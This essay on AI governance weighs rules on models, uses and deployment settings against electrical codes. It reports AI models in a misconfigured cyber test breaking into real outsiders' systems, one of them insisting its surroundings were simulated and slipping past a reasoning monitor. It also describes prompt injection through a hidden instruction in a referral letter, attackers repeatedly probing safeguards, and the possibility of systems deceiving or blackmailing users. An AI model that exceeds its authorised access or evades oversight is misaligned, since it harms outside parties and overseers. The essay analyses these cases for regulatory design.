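In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, opposes rules on development. It argues that the law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer but has no special regime for making hammers. Christopher Covino, writing for the think tank CEPA in 2024, compared rules that bind only deployers to regulating drivers but not carmakers. A car is a better comparison than a hammer for a product that can do much of a task by itself. Punishing users also works badly when nobody can identify them,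 and it would not undo an epidemic that one of them had caused.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger argument for regulating uses. One model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen tenants. These uses share little except technical features, such as the model's size and the computation used to train it, so a rule that covers them all tends to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

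Rules about technique also encourage companies to evade them by switching techniques. After the EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed companies turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, a method that may be no safer.

Wang and colleagues still accept rules on the technology when three conditions hold: rules on use are impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the costs. Help with making a biological weapon could meet all three. A wrong triage ranking doesn't meet the first, because a regulator can find the hospital and require a nurse to check the ranking.

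Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object to regulating either models or their uses. A law on models must pick out the dangerous ones. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly took fewer, yet it beat many leading models of its time at programming, partly because it used more computation to work out each answer. A law that instead covered models with dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, but it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

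Their example of a bad law on AI uses is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects access to jobs or services. An employer that used a chatbot to help write a job advertisement might have needed both. This is a fair objection to a vague duty that applies widely. It is a weaker objection to a rule like the illustrative one for medication orders, which applies only when an agent can change an order and specifies what the hospital must install.

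Ball and Ramakrishnan's other objection is harder to answer. They argue that a system might deceive or blackmail its own users, who have little chance of detecting and fixing the problem. They would address such dangers by regulating the developer, for instance any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI. Such a law could cover a company's failure to protect a secret training method, which neither a model test nor a hospital inspection would reveal. But it would miss a small company that adapted someone else's published model for a dangerous purpose.

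### Agents that leave their setting

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) warned that AI could do harm during development and testing, before any deployment rule applied, and that a capable system would be hard to confine to one domain. Both warnings apply to four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, though these were far milder than the disasters he had in mind.

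A partner company built cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had to break into a target computer and retrieve hidden text. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the models internet access, and they broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. As is normal in such tests, the models were running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's released products have.

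The missing safeguards matter for a location rule because the testers left them out based on a wrong description of where the models were. An electrician who leaves out a GFCI because the plan says "dry store" makes the same kind of mistake if the room has a sink, although he will probably notice the sink.

One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. Another stopped once it concluded that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic later reran parts of the test with altered evidence, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no attempt at concealment. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to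 attack a computer.

A safeguard should therefore not depend on an agent's account of where it is. Anthropic found that a monitor reading the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted that reasoning. Newer monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

Defenders of location rules can reply that a good rule would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A code could require verified isolation in testing laboratories. Before each test, a technician would try to reach a public website from the model's machine, which takes about as long as pressing the test button on a GFCI.

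An agent that needs the internet is a harder case. A hospital can't isolate an agent that orders supplies, because the agent has to contact outside firms. The hospital could limit it to a list of approved addresses, so that if the agent misjudged its surroundings, the result would usually be a refused connection. But the list would not stop the agent from placing a harmful order with an approved supplier.

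### Uses that nobody declared

The testers had at least described their setting, but nobody has described the use when a hospital buys a chatbot for writing letters and a doctor asks it which of two patients to see first. A witness told Canadian MPs that no one could count the uses of a tool like ChatGPT, and compared regulating them one by one to a losing game of whac-a-mole, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. The witness was talking about the more extreme risks. For ordinary risks, drafters can protect people in settings they already know to be dangerous without a complete list of uses.

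Undeclared uses are a problem for electrical codes too. A resident can run an extension lead from a bedroom to the edge of the bath. But the lead is visible and its length is limited, whereas a doctor may be using an AI model through a private phone and account, beyond the reach of the hospital's inspector and network.

The hospital can block unapproved tools from its patient records and supply an approved tool that is just as quick. The chatbot's provider can see more of what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that misuse is easier to detect afterwards, from an account's hundreds of requests, than by judging each request as it arrives. A provider could notice that an account ranks job applicants every Monday and move the customer to a product with hiring safeguards. But software would have to read many private conversations to find such patterns, and it would not catch a tired doctor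 who asks only one question.

Hair dryers once posed a similar problem, because people plug them into any socket, including old ones without a GFCI. Manufacturers therefore built shock protection into the dryer. A general chatbot also needs some built-in protection. If a user describes chest pain, for instance, it should advise an emergency call, whether the user is at home or in a waiting room.

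### People who try to defeat the safeguard

Criminals and other attackers continually look for ways round the safeguards on AI models, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), whereas electric current doesn't try to get round a GFCI.

This limits what a laboratory test can show. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 gets past a safeguard and attempts are independent. A laboratory makes 3,000 attempts, as in the illustrative medication rule, and an attacker's software makes 50,000.

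- Chance that the laboratory finds nothing: (1 − 0.0001)^3,000 = 74 per cent
- Chance that the attacker gets through at least once: 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000 = 99 per cent

A GFCI that failed once in 10,000 shocks would be an excellent device. An AI safeguard with the same failure rate would probably pass its test and then fail against the first determined attacker. Attackers may need fewer than 10,000 attempts, because they learn from their failures and share what works.

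Ball and Ramakrishnan mention prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Some safeguards are more exposed to it than others. For example, a referral letter could contain a hidden instruction to the triage system to put that patient first. A filter might miss it, but a nurse who compares the ranking with the patient in front of her has a fair chance of catching the mistake. If the system's account lacks permission to reorder the queue, an attacker would have to find a flaw in the database software instead, and software companies have long experience of patching such flaws.

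A code could therefore keep the same filter requirement while laboratories change the test cases every week. The laboratories would have to keep some cases secret, so a filter's certificate would be harder for outsiders to check than a GFCI's.

### The same fault in many places

A faulty GFCI endangers one household, but if a thousand hospitals use triage systems built on the same model, one bad update can affect all of them at once.

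Suppose a thousand hospitals each have a system that fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures have separate causes, about one hospital loses its system on a typical day, and neighbouring hospitals can take some of its patients. If the failures share a single cause, all thousand systems fail on the same day. The total number of failures is the same in the long run, but no neighbouring hospital has a working system when they happen together.

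McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) warn in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that a safeguard can share the fault it should catch, which engineers call a common mode failure. If a company adapts the same model to write medication orders and to check them, both versions may overlook the same error. Even two different models may have similar limitations if their developers trained them on the same data.

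An inspector who visits hospitals one at a time could pass every one and miss the danger of their AI systems failing together. McDermid and colleagues propose that a national AI regulator consider this kind of danger, for example by asking what would happen if the booking systems for all forms of transport failed at once. No single transport regulator is responsible for that question.

The party that pays for a fault may not be the one that caused it. Covino cites the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024. Delta Air Lines cancelled flights after the update and faced investigations and lawsuits, but Covino expected CrowdStrike to escape most of the legal consequences. A location rule can require hospitals to practise working without AI, which would limit the damage from a bad update. But only the developer can test the update properly, release it to a few customers first and reverse it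 if it fails.

### Eight months against three years

The test incidents also show how fast models change. One of them, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was describing as an older model by September. An edition of the NEC, by comparison, lasts three years. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. That is an improvement, but a drafter who had set a safeguard's strength by Mythos 5's rate would have used the wrong figure for the newer models.

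A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that tests before release cannot cover a tool that does not exist yet, and recommends continuous evaluation in real use. The planted-error test for prescribers would suit this approach, since a hospital could run it every month.

But rapid change is at least as much of a problem for rules on models. A computing threshold becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to train capable models with less computing. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the EU AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold without a new law, while SB 53, California's law on frontier models, requires a yearly reassessment. A rule that an agent's account may only save drafts doesn't mention the model, so it need not change when the model does. Stanovsky and colleagues favour sorting rules by application partly because officials would not have to keep up with how models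 work internally.

The list of settings goes out of date. A list written in 2022 would probably not have included agents that change medication orders. Technical standards can also be late, as the EU's were. An AI code would need a much faster emergency procedure than the NFPA's.

### What governments already require of models

The EU's AI Act regulates models as well as uses. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks, according to the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that define this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). In that paper's hiring example, a system that evaluates candidates is high-risk because of its use, but the model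 underneath may pose a systemic risk while the developer is still training it.

These duties began in August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The office can demand documents, obtain access to a model and order corrections, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that evaluators may see the source code. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide yearly turnover above €500 million, 3 per cent of that turnover.

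In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) argues that a separate category for general-purpose models is inconsistent with a truly risk-based law. A computing threshold does reveal little about any particular harm, but it is useful for giving the AI Office a short list of companies to question.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal AI law, reports that three American states have passed laws on safety frameworks for the most advanced models, and that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of such models on criteria it has not specified. An electrician whose work fails inspection can look up the section of the code he broke, but a developer cannot design a model to meet criteria it does not know. Blocking a whole model also stops its harmless uses along with the dangerous ones. By contrast, California's order to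 Waymo barred its driverless cars from freeways but let its city service continue.

Laws that treat models and systems separately also need a clear boundary between the two. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes defining a model as only the trained parameters and their architecture. A separate output filter would then be part of the system, so a duty on model providers might not cover it. The paper accepts this narrow definition as long as each duty falls on an identifiable party. Otherwise two companies may do the same work, or each may assume the other is doing it.

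### Product rules and location rules

Electrical codes were never meant to work alone, and that is the best reply to all these objections. Product standards limit how much current an appliance may leak, and the NEC requires a GFCI in the bathroom in case an appliance leaks more. The ATEX laws similarly divide the work between maker and employer. Covino points out that hospitals need both backup generators and a power supplier, and American grid operators have their own reliability standards.

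McDermid and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a humanoid robot. In a care home, it needs a limit on the force it uses near frail residents, while in a factory the most important safeguard may be a way to disable its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. They would leave such decisions to the regulators of each field, and a national AI regulator would deal with general-purpose models and share what it learned. The table shows one way the field regulators and the national regulator could divide responsibility for the dangers.

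| Danger | Rules on the model or its developer | Rules on the deployment setting |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a cyberattack | Tests before release, refusals, monitoring of accounts | Defences at the places under attack |
| Sexual images of children | Control of training data, refusals | Very little |
| A wrong triage ranking | Disclosure of known failures | A nurse's confirmation |
| An agent that leaves its task | Training to stop when authorisation is unclear | Limited permissions, verified isolation |
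| Undeclared use | Safe defaults in the product | Control of access to records |
| One fault in many hospitals | Gradual updates that the developer can reverse | A practised fallback |

Location rules can provide most of the protection against triage errors and against harm from agents with a defined task. They can do very little about abusive images, and they protect against cyberattacks only in the places that follow them. Undeclared use requires both location rules and safeguards on the model itself.

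The layers also depend on each other. A hospital needs to know roughly how often and in what ways its triage system will be wrong before it can decide how many nurses should check the rankings. McDermid and colleagues want developers' tests to describe types of failure that engineers can look for in a particular setting. They noted in early 2025 that attacks on model safeguards still succeeded tens of per cent of the time in some tests, whereas a traditional safety engineer may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Whether tens of per cent is tolerable depends on where people use the model.

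This division is hardest to maintain for published models. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer monitor accounts or recall the copies, and a user with some skill can train the refusals out of it. The places under attack then have to rely on their own defences, and a village clinic can afford much less protection than a power company.
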